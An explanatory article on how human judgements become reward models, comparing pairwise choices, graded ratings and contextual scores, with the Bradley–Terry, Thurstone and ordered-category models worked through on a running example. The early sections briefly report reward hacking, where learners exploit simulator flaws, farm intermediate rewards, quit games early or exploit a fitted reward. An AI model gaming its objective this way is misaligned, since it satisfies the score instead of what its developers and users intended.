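# Pairwise choices, coarse ratings and contextual scores as human feedback for learned objectives

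## How human judgements become an objective that a machine optimises

A learned objective is a function that a computer fits to human judgements and an optimiser then maximises, in place of a formula that a person has written. Chatbot developers use learned objectives to steer language models towards answers that people prefer, roboticists use them to train movements, and designers use them to tune the colours of photographs. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, the learned objective is called a reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters judge items, which may be texts, images, clips of a robot moving or sets of parameter values. A rater may choose between two items, grade a single item on a short scale, or give a number relative to a stated reference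 point.

### Why anyone learns a goal instead of writing it

The older way to give a machine an objective is to write it down, and for many tasks this fails. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear how anyone would construct a suitable reward function from the robot's sensor readings. An engineer can write a simpler function that roughly captures the task, but the optimiser will often find behaviour that scores high on it without satisfying the engineer. This is usually called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of programs that exploited flaws in a simulated environment, accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the actual goal, or left a game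 early to avoid negative rewards.

A person could also demonstrate the task, and the machine could copy the demonstration or infer a reward from it. That works only where somebody can perform the task well, which rules out tasks such as controlling a body with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. Judging takes less skill. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that somebody who cannot yet write a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

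Having a person score everything the machine does is impractical, because a reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people judge a small sample of its behaviour, a function fitted to those judgements scores the rest, and the optimiser maximises the function's scores. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment.

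### The loop

Ou, Mayer and colleagues wrote *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) in 2022. They built a feedback loop simple enough to trace in full. Their system summarises news articles using a language model with four adjustable settings, including a length limit and a temperature, which controls how random the wording is. The system picks some settings and produces one or more summaries, which a person judges. A second program then fits a function to all the judgements so far that estimates how much that person would like the result of each combination of settings. An optimiser picks the combination most worth trying next, either because the function predicts that the person will like the result or because there are few judgements of similar settings. The person judges the new summaries, and the process repeats. In the first four rounds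 there were too few judgements to fit the function, so the system tried settings spread across the whole range. From the fifth round the optimiser chose the settings, and participants could stop once they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

The 2017 experiments used the same loop on a larger scale, with all its steps running at the same time. A program acted in a simulated world while a learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its predicted reward. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, and a neural network learned to predict the answers. With 900 such comparisons, in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function. Language models go through much the same process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes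 the standard sequence. Developers first train the model on answers that people have written, then collect comparisons between pairs of its own answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and finally adjust the language model to get high scores from it.

An optimiser can exploit a learned objective much as it exploits a written one. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their human judgements at the start, the program drifted into behaviour unlike anything the raters had seen, where the fitted function captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated endlessly. One remedy is to collect judgements on the new behaviour as it appears. Another, common in language-model training, is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

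### Utility, learned objective and observation model

The loop assumes that each item has a *utility* for a given rater, a single number that measures how good the item is by that rater's standards. Nobody observes this number, but the learned objective estimates it with a function that takes an item and returns a number. The *observation model* is a formula that gives the probability of each possible answer when the utilities are known. It uses probabilities because the same rater may answer differently when shown the same two items on different days.

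Fitting adjusts the learned objective to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible under the observation model. In the 2017 work, the observation model made the probability of choosing a clip depend on the difference in total reward between the two clips (the Bradley–Terry model). It also included a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy cases. A different format of judgement needs a different observation model, but the underlying utilities can stay the same.

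People may not have utilities in this sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences satisfy a few conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. The conditions include having a preference between any two options and never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert holds that essentially none of the conditions is true of raters, whose preferences drift while they work, change with the framing of the question, and combine helpfulness, tone, length and much else into one number. This is a strong objection to treating the fitted number as a measure of what somebody really wants, but a weaker one to using it as a predictor, and the backflips show that a rough predictor can be enough. When preferences run in a circle, no assignment of numbers can fit them, and what the optimiser receives depends partly on which pairs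 the raters happened to see.

### Three summaries in three formats

Suppose three summaries of a news article have utilities A = 2.0, B = 1.5 and C = 0 for a certain rater, so that A is a little better than B and both are far better than C. Nobody would have these figures in practice, but assuming them lets us check what each feedback format preserves. If the rater makes no mistakes, they answer as follows.

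| Format | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two is better? | A over B; A over C; B over C |
| Coarse rating, five steps | How good is this summary, from 1 to 5? | A: 4; B: 4; C: 2 |
| Coarse rating, two steps | Thumbs up or thumbs down? | A: up; B: up; C: down |
| Contextual score, B as reference | How much better or worse than B? | A: +0.5; C: −1.5 |
| Contextual score, C as reference | How much better or worse than C? | A: +2.0; B: +1.5 |

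A *pairwise choice* records only which of two items the rater judged better. "A over B" and "A over C" are recorded in the same way, even if the gap in quality between A and C is four times the gap between A and B. The size of a gap shows only when the rater compares each pair many times, because they will sometimes pick B over A but hardly ever C over A.

A *coarse rating* is a grade for a single item on a scale with few steps, from thumbs up or down to about ten points. This rater gives a 4 to anything between 1.0 and 2.5, so A and B get the same grade and the difference between them is lost. A more generous rater, who moves from 4 to 5 at 1.8, would give A a 5 and B a 4 for the same utilities. The level at which a rater moves from one grade to the next is a *grade boundary*. Although the ratings lose detail, they show that B is acceptable and C is not. The choices can't show this, because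 they would have been the same if all three summaries had been dreadful, with the same gaps between them.

*Contextual score* has no single standard definition. Here it means a graded or numeric judgement whose meaning depends on a stated context, such as a second item, a reference, a price or the set of items shown together. In the table, the same item A scores +0.5 beside B and +2.0 beside C. The table also makes the simplifying assumption that the rater answers in units of utility, whereas real interfaces mostly offer steps such as "slightly better" and "much better".

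Researchers classify these judgements differently. Lambert counts graded comparisons as rankings, whether they use five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Ou and colleagues classify an interface that asks how far one item lies from another as a rating of one item, and note that the meaning of a rating value can differ with the context. They also tested a hybrid, in which people place several items at once on labelled positions from "Terrible" to "Excellent", with ties allowed. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use the term ordinal feedback, and object that two-way choices discard ties and answers like "slightly better". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) treats graded comparisons and scalar feedback as separate families. All the judgements grouped here as contextual scores need to be stored with their context, because the number cannot be interpreted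 without it.

### Where the formats came from

Pairwise choice as a measuring method is about a century old. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered how to put handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale of excellence. Observers contradict themselves from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone made the contradictions do the measuring. Each specimen, on this account, produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. If two specimens lie close together, the fluctuations will often reverse their order; if they lie far apart, seldom. In the simplest case, with equal and independent fluctuations, the distance between two specimens is

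S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve below which lies the proportion of judgements in favour of the first. An observer who prefers the first specimen 76 times in 100 gives x₁₂ ≈ 0.71 and so a distance of about 1.0, in units of the fluctuation's standard deviation. Thurstone called such formulas "observation equations", and had no illusions about the scale itself, which was "at best an artificial construct".

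Five years later the social psychologist Rensis Likert published a technique for measuring attitudes. People responded to many statements, each on five steps from strong approval to strong disapproval, and Likert added up their responses. Machine-learning researchers now use "Likert scale" for a single graded answer, even one about a pair of items. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) cites Thurstone and Likert as early sources for the two most common forms of human feedback in psychometrics, rankings and ratings.

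Optimisers began using human judgements much later. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) presents a "preference gallery", first published in 2007. The gallery shows a user two or more computer-generated animations, asks which is preferable, and infers a hidden valuation function from the answers. The stated reason was that people excel at comparing and find it less burdensome than scoring. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. The 2017 work then scaled the idea up to deep neural networks.

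Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, above all on the robot tasks. They published no measurement of human consistency in the two formats, but they did run a related test in which a program with access to the true reward replaced the human rater. On the robot tasks, fitting the program's comparisons worked much better than fitting its exact scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better. This test is evidence about how easily a network fits each kind of data, but not about how consistent people are. Pairwise choices still became the norm. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains language models on preferences now reduces the judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer and keeps any ratings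 as supplementary data.

### What a choice of format turns on

Effort is the consideration practitioners raise most readily, but they disagree about which kind of feedback takes less. The 2010 tutorial describes comparisons as the easier task, while *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give. Ou and colleagues tested six interfaces with 360 people, half of whom judged summaries and half photographs. Participants who rated one item at a time went through more rounds than those who chose between two. Those who ranked several items at once spent longer on each round than those who saw a pair, but no longer per item. The rating and choice interfaces used different optimisers, which the researchers had compared only in simulation, so some of the difference in rounds may come from the optimisers.

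Comparing formats by time per answer is of little use without knowing how much information each answer gives. Asking this rater to choose between A and C yields almost no information because the outcome is nearly certain beforehand, whereas the choice between A and B is harder to predict. A grade has more possible values than a choice, but this rater's grades did not distinguish A from B. Each format is also subject to different kinds of noise, which is variation in answers that does not come from the utilities, such as a lapse of attention or a grade boundary that shifts over an afternoon.

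More data will average out much of the noise, but it will not supply information that the feedback format does not record. Adding 10 to the utility of all three summaries does not change the probability of any pairwise choice, which is why, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, only differences in reward are identifiable from pairs. A developer with a million choices among A, B and C would know their order and spacing very well, but could not tell from the choices whether any of them was fit to publish.

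## Pairwise choices: turning a preference into a training signal

Pairwise choices record which of two items was preferred, but an optimiser needs a number for each item. An observation model relates the choices to those numbers, and it is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to work on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

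### From noisy impressions to a probability

Suppose that a rater who looks at item i forms an impression equal to its utility u(i) plus some noise e(i), and then chooses whichever item made the stronger impression. The rater picks i over j whenever

e(j) − e(i) < u(i) − u(j)

so the probability of that choice depends on how the difference between the two noise terms varies. If each term independently follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

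P(i over j) = σ(u(i) − u(j)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The logistic function σ equals one half when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as the gap d grows. Thurstone's model of 1927 starts from the same story with Gaussian noise. If the noise on each item has standard deviation s, then

P(i over j) = Φ((u(i) − u(j)) / (√2 · s))

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. For the three summaries with utilities A = 2.0, B = 1.5 and C = 0, the two models give these probabilities:

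| Choice | Gap in utility | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| A over C | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Hamilton and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry and Gaussian models usually give very similar fits. The models differ more when the gap between two items is large. At a gap of 6, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater will pick the worse item about once in 400 tries, while the Gaussian model predicts about once in 5,000. A careless mistake on an easy pair therefore affects a Gaussian fit more.

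In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. Here those odds are 1.65 to 1 and 4.48 to 1, so the odds of choosing A over C are 7.39 to 1, which corresponds to the probability of 0.88 in the table. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the model can be derived from this rule alone. A developer can use the rule to predict the answer for a pair that no rater has seen, provided that real choices obey it.

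The noise can also come from differences between raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula for raters who are each perfectly consistent but biased in different ways, so that the randomness comes from which rater receives the pair. A 62% share for A over B gives a fitted gap of 0.5 whether it comes from one person who hesitates or from a hundred people of whom 62 firmly prefer A.

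### The log loss

To fit the utilities to the recorded answers, developers usually minimise the log loss. For a single answer in which item w beat item l, it is

L = −log p, where p = σ(u(w) − u(l))

and its gradient is

∂L/∂u(w) = −(1 − p) and ∂L/∂u(l) = 1 − p

Each gradient descent step therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is proportional to 1 − p, the probability the model had given to the opposite choice.

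Suppose the current estimates are already correct and the step size is 0.1. If the rater chooses A over C, as expected, p is 0.88, so A rises by 0.012 and C falls by 0.012. If the rater chooses C over A, p is only 0.12, so A falls by 0.088 and C rises by 0.088. The less likely choice moves the estimates about seven times as far but occurs about one-seventh as often, so the two kinds of step cancel over many comparisons. The estimates settle where the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as the model allows. Formally, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states, minimising the log loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the human labels to the model's predictions.

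A surprising answer may be a mistake, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by building a 10% chance of a random answer into their model. If the rater picks an item that the model scores 5 units below the other, the gradient of the plain log loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. With the allowance for random answers, the magnitude falls to about 0.11, because a mistake is now the more likely explanation.

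In a reward model for text, the utilities are outputs of a neural network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual way to build one, which is to replace the word-prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs a single number. The gradient from one answer about A and C changes the network's weights, which also shifts the scores of other texts that the network represents similarly.

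### What the answers leave open

Pairwise choices determine only differences in utility, and they leave even the scale of those differences open. If β stands for the rater's accuracy, the model becomes

P(i over j) = σ(β · (u(i) − u(j)))

and utilities of 20, 15 and 0 with β = 0.1 give exactly the same probabilities as 2.0, 1.5 and 0 with β = 1. Developers normally fix β at 1, which means that they measure utility in units of the rater's noise.

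The size of a fitted gap therefore depends on how often raters disagree. A second rater with the same utilities as the first, but three times as accurate, would pick A over B 82% of the time instead of 62%, and a fit with β = 1 would give a gap of 1.5 instead of 0.5. Without further information, nobody can tell whether the second rater cares more about the difference or judges more carefully.

Measuring disagreement also takes repeated comparisons, which are rare in training data for language models. Sun and colleagues contrast these data with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing language models. It had collected 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate utility for every answer, so the network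 has to combine information from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues proved that such a network can still recover the true reward up to an additive constant as data accumulate, assuming that the reward varies smoothly with the text's numerical representation and that very unequal pairs are rare.

When each item has its own utility, it also matters which pairs the raters see. The data can place two items on a common scale only if a chain of compared pairs links them. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, a developer could add 100 to the utilities of both C and D without changing the probability of any recorded answer. A neural network will still score all four items on one scale, but it places the two groups relative to each other by generalising, with no direct comparison to check the result. Language-model data have this gap wherever raters compare only answers to the same prompt,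 so the comparisons do not settle trade-offs between prompts.

Finite estimates require more than connected comparisons. Lester Ford's 1957 condition is that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. If raters never choose C, the likelihood keeps rising as C's utility falls, so the best fit is minus infinity. The error-free rater in the earlier table would cause this problem for all three summaries. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large values, and the reported gap then depends partly on that decision.

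### Ties and cycles

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties among the Bradley–Terry model's limitations, since the model forces a strict preference even between equally good answers. One remedy is to let the rater declare a winner only when the difference between the two impressions exceeds a threshold t:

P(i over j) = σ(u(i) − u(j) − t)

P(j over i) = σ(u(j) − u(i) − t)

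The remaining probability is that of a tie. With t = 0.5, the rater calls A and B equal 23% of the time and A and C equal 11% of the time. Ties are most common between items of similar utility, so a tie is evidence of a small gap, and a developer who discards ties loses that evidence. A simpler remedy keeps the original model and records a tie as half a win for each item, which pulls the two utilities together. But this treats two raters who both find two summaries equal the same as two raters who prefer opposite ones.

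Cycles are harder to repair. Suppose raters compare three summaries and choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 80 of 100 comparisons. Each summary then wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. For a given number of comparisons per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each item's total wins, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, so all three summaries get the same utility. The fitted model predicts a 50% chance of either summary winning in every pair, although raters favour one of them 80% of the time, and it would predict the same if the cycle were reversed.

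The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair, even if their preferences stay the same. If they compare A and B 300 times instead of 100 and still choose A 80% of the time, the best fit becomes about 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B. An optimiser would now select A, even though raters choose C over A four times out of five.

When all pairs appear equally often, the fit ranks items in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals the voters place below it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) for this result. The Borda count is a defensible way to combine conflicting answers, but a single score per item still cannot reproduce a cycle, so some researchers have proposed dropping the requirement that every item have one score.

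### Order consistency and plain classifiers

An optimiser that only has to pick the best of several answers doesn't need accurate gaps between their utilities. Squaring a set of positive utilities, for example, distorts the gaps but leaves the best item on top. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs only *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks any two items in the same order as the true utility does. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to pursue this, but it also estimates the probability that one answer is preferred to another, which may be a harder task than the optimiser requires.

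Their alternative splits each comparison into two separate training examples, one item labeled "won" and the other labeled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the item alone, and its log-odds serve as the reward. This method can use standard tools such as decision trees, which do not fit easily with the paired Bradley–Terry loss.

The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using three language models, each with and without fine-tuning, and two public datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters, and noise made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. To test each fitted model, the researchers had it choose the best of 500 answers and scored its choice with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and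 their performance fell less as the labels got worse, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated raters made errors according to a logistic function of the true gap, so the Bradley–Terry model described their behaviour correctly, yet it still did worse in the noisier conditions. With limited data, the right formula therefore does not guarantee the best reward model. However, the test measures ranking, so a classifier could score well even if it badly distorted the gaps. Gaps matter when the optimiser has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss, or a higher reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

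A classifier's score for an item also depends on which opponents the item is compared with. If A is compared only with B, while B is compared with C three times as often as with A, then A wins 62% of its comparisons and B wins 71%. A classifier that learns those rates ranks B above A, even though A usually beats B. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the opponent's strength and ranks them correctly. Random pairing removes most of this problem, and the main comparison in the experiments used randomly sampled pairs.

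### Response time as a signal of strength

If the strength of a preference matters and each pair appears only once, a developer needs evidence of strength other than repeated choices. One candidate is the rater's response time, which takes no extra effort to record. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions between two options, gives this tendency a mathematical form. The rater accumulates evidence over time, starting from zero. The total drifts towards the better item at a speed equal to the gap in utility, d, and random fluctuations push it up and down along the way. When the total reaches an upper barrier at a, the rater chooses the first item, and at a lower barrier of −a, the second. The model implies

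P(first over second) = σ(2a · d)

mean decision time = (a / d) · tanh(a · d)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with an accuracy of 2a. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the two formulas combine into

d / a = mean choice / mean decision time

Setting a = 0.5 reproduces the probabilities of the running example and shows what the times add. The time units are arbitrary.

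| Gap in utility | Chance of choosing the better item | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.245 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.190 |
| 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.083 |
| 12.0 | 0.99999 | 0.042 |

When the gap grows from 6 to 12, the mean response time halves, but the choices change so little that a developer would need thousands of them to tell the two gaps apart. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times added little when preferences were weak. The same paper interprets the barrier as the rater's caution. Caution and strong preference both make choices consistent, but a cautious rater is slow and a rater with a strong preference is fast, so response times can help to distinguish the two.

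In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) compared fitting a reward to choices alone with fitting it to choices and response times. For a reward that is a weighted sum of an item's features, they proved that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, because large weights make most answers predictable. With response times, the error grows only polynomially. By their variance formulas, at the gap of 6 in the table, one answer with its response time is worth roughly 34 answers without.

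Their method has to predict the mean response time for each pair because a single recorded time is very noisy, and mistakes in that prediction could distort the reward. They therefore first fit a rough reward model and a predictor of response times, then fit the final reward model with a loss designed so that small errors from the first stage largely cancel. The method outperformed the ordinary log loss on a dataset of generated images. But the researchers had simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real raters satisfy them.

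Two experiments with people suggest that response times help predict choices. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used an experiment in which people chose between payments at different dates. They fitted a model to 100 choices per person and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times made the predictions more accurate than using choices alone. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used choices between pairs of foods by 42 people. Given 16 earlier answers from people outside the training group, their model predicted new answers with an accuracy of 0.705 when it used response times and 0.631 when it didn't. Both experiments used short, simple options, which take far less reading than two long chatbot answers.

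The main objection to this is that slow answers have other causes. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* lists several within the drift-diffusion model, including the rater's caution, the time needed to take in the options and press a key, an initial bias towards one side, and where the rater's attention goes. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that reading time may vary with the passage. Fast answers are ambiguous too, since errors in difficult tasks are often faster than correct responses. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) criticised psychologists for inferring mental processes from reaction times without allowing for such differences between tasks.

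The procedure can also hide the signal in response times. In an experiment on social decisions, *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* found that people answered faster as the gap in utility between the options grew, even under time pressure. When they had to wait before answering, the relationship was much weaker and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Many had probably made up their minds during the wait, so the recorded time no longer measured how long they took to decide.

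*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less because it ranks response times instead of converting them into utilities. It sorts comparisons by speed within a group where times should be comparable, such as the answers of one rater, and trains the utility function to give faster answers larger gaps between the two options. When each group contains only one rater's answers, a naturally slow rater causes no distortion, because the method never ranks that person's times against anyone else's. With a single comparison in each group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. On synthetic data with simulated times, it matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

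Response times were a poor signal of preference strength in real judgements of chatbot answers. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts, and found that times gave poor results even within groups. They suspect the annotation form was responsible, because it also asked for reasons and for ratings of several qualities, so the times covered much more than the choice. The raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear helped a little, with a gain of 0.6 percentage points on the benchmark RewardBench 2 that could have been chance. The best signal was agreement among the four people who judged each pair, which raised the score by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry and matched its final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement is the same evidence of strength that the Bradley–Terry model extracts from repeated choices,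 but unlike response times, it requires paying for four judgements of every pair.

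## Coarse ratings: grades, grade boundaries and thumbs up or down

A rater who grades one item relies on a personal standard of what counts as poor, fair or good, because there is no second item to compare it with. A developer can learn from such grades either by regression, which treats them as numbers on an evenly spaced scale, or with the ordered-category model, which treats them as labels for ranges of utility.

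### Grades as numbers

For regression, the developer codes poor, fair and good as 1, 2 and 3 and fits a function f that minimises the squared error

L = (f(x) − g)²

where g is the grade of item x. If many raters grade the same item, f(x) settles at their average grade. The method assumes that the step from poor to fair covers as much utility as the step from fair to good, and raters may not use the scale that way. A linguistics paper, *Asymmetries in the Acceptability and Felicity of English Negative Dependencies*, gives the example of people who hesitate to give the lowest grade, which makes the distance between 1 and 2 larger than the distance between 2 and 3.

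Researchers disagree about how much harm the assumption does. *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* cites a warning by Liddell and Kruschke that it can distort effect sizes and even reverse differences between groups. *Development of the SWB-HL* cites others who find regression adequate for five-point ratings unless the answers are extremely skewed. In that project, 173 people rated 18 statements about well-being, and the average ratings from the two methods correlated at 0.92. Both methods rated much the same statements high or low, but an optimiser searches for the very best items, and regression has particular trouble at the top of the scale.

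### Grades as ranges of utility

In the ordered-category model, the rater forms a noisy impression of the item's utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and reports the range it falls in. Psychometricians have long used such models. *Method of successive dichotomizations* names the Samejima graded response model and the Andrich rating scale model as the most common, and both estimate the grade boundaries from the data. The version below is a simple form of Samejima's model.

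Let b(k) be the boundary between grade k and the next grade up. With logistic noise,

P(grade above k) = σ(u − b(k))

P(grade = k) = σ(u − b(k−1)) − σ(u − b(k))

where the lowest grade has no lower boundary, so its first term is 1, and the highest has no upper boundary, so its second term is 0. With boundaries at 0.5 and 1.75, the three summaries get these grades:

| Summary | Utility | Poor | Fair | Good | Average grade |
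|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 2.38 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 2.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.53 |

The loss for one answer is L = −log P(grade = g), and its gradient is

∂L/∂u = σ(u − b(g−1)) + σ(u − b(g)) − 1

If the estimates are already correct and the step size is 0.1, a grade of good raises A by 0.044, fair lowers it by 0.038 and poor lowers it by 0.082. These steps average to zero when weighted by how often each grade occurs. Gradient descent can fit the boundaries at the same time as the utilities.

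Regression would do nearly as well for these three summaries, because the gap between B and C is about three times the gap between A and B in both average grade and utility. But two excellent summaries with utilities of 4 and 6 would have average grades of 2.88 and 2.98, a difference of 0.11, while the average grades of A and C, whose utilities also differ by 2, differ by 0.85. Squared error would also pull any score above 3 down to 3 whenever the rater answered "good", although that grade gives no reason to lower it.

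A related loss splits each grade into yes-or-no questions. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used four grades, so the questions are whether the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of their log losses, and the reward is the expected grade. To produce the grades, another language model read ordinary chatbot conversations and judged from the user's next message how satisfied the user was. After the researchers dropped neutral cases, 186,000 examples remained.

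Their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style and length distort a reward model's judgments. Conventional reward models typically learn from pairwise choices, and the best of the eight compared scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, their model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. The models differed in their training data as well as their losses, so these scores do not isolate the effect of using grades.

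### A thumbs-up is a comparison with a boundary

With two grades there is only one boundary, b, and the ordered-category model becomes

P(thumbs up) = σ(u − b)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with b in place of the second item's utility, so a thumbs-up is equivalent to choosing the item over an imaginary one on the boundary. With b = 0.5, A gets a thumbs-up 82% of the time, B 73% and C 38%. On a longer scale, a grade of fair means that the item was preferred to an imaginary one on the first boundary but not to one on the second.

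The boundary acts as an imaginary opponent and provides the reference level that pairwise choices lack. Adding 10 to the utilities of A, B and C would make a thumbs-down very rare, but adding 10 to the boundary as well would restore the original ratings. Ratings therefore determine how far each item is from the boundary. From that distance, a developer can tell whether raters would accept the best summary or just dislike it less than the others.

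Ratings can also put items on a common scale when no chain of comparisons links them. Suppose raters compare A only with B and C only with D. One person who grades all four items puts both pairs on one scale, because the same grade boundary applies to all four. This doesn't work if one person grades A and B and another grades C and D, because adding 100 to the scores of C and D and to the second person's boundary would not change the probability of any answer. Raters therefore need to grade some of the same items or share a standard.

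Raters often do not share the same grade boundaries. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes one reviewer who gives five stars to anything that is not bad and another who keeps five stars for products that exceed expectations. In the running example, a stricter rater with boundaries at 2.5 and 3.75 would give A the same grade that the first rater gives C. If the strict rater graded A and the first rater graded C, regression on the pooled grades would give the two summaries the same score. A developer with enough grades from each rater can fit separate boundaries for each one, but this does not help if a rater's standard drifts during a session.

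Grades also distinguish poorly between items above the top boundary. A rater would call a summary with a utility of 4 good 90% of the time and one with a utility of 6 good 99% of the time, so it would take many ratings to tell them apart. Asked to choose between the two, the same rater would pick the better one 88% of the time. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it produces more items above the top boundary. Once nearly every item is good, another rating adds little information, whereas a choice between two items is as informative at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

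### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used grades to train simulated robots. A person watches one short clip at a time and grades it. A neural network predicts a reward for each moment of the clip, and the total, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, serves as the clip's utility R. If grade i covers the range from R(i) to R(i+1), its probability is

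Q(i) = exp(−k · (R − R(i)) · (R − R(i+1))) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and k is larger for a more consistent rater. The exponent is positive only for the range that contains R, so that grade is the most likely. Dividing the probabilities of two neighbouring grades gives

log(Q(i) / Q(i−1)) = k · (R(i+1) − R(i−1)) · (R − R(i))

so the decision between neighbouring grades is again a logistic comparison with the boundary between them. With two grades, the formula reduces exactly to σ(k · (R − b)).

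The method sets the boundaries so that the number of clips in each grade matches the rater's count. Suppose a person grades 60 of 100 clips poor, 30 fair and 10 good. The method sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted return (total reward), then puts the first boundary halfway between the returns of the 60th and 61st clips and the second halfway between those of the 90th and 91st. A stricter rater gives more low grades and so gets higher boundaries.

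Because all the grades lie along one line, this loss penalizes a prediction more the further it falls from the correct range. With four equal ranges and k = 30, the value used in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), a clip with the top grade incurs a loss of 2.5 if the network predicts 0.6, which is in the neighbouring range, and 18 if it predicts 0.1. Wu, White and colleagues object that the loss ignores the order of the grades and so penalizes confusing a 4 with a 3 as much as confusing it with a 1, but that is true only of a classifier with an unrelated output for each grade. They added a regression loss, and the combination consistently beat the original method on six simulated tasks with 2,000 synthetic grades, though probably not because the original loss ignored the order.

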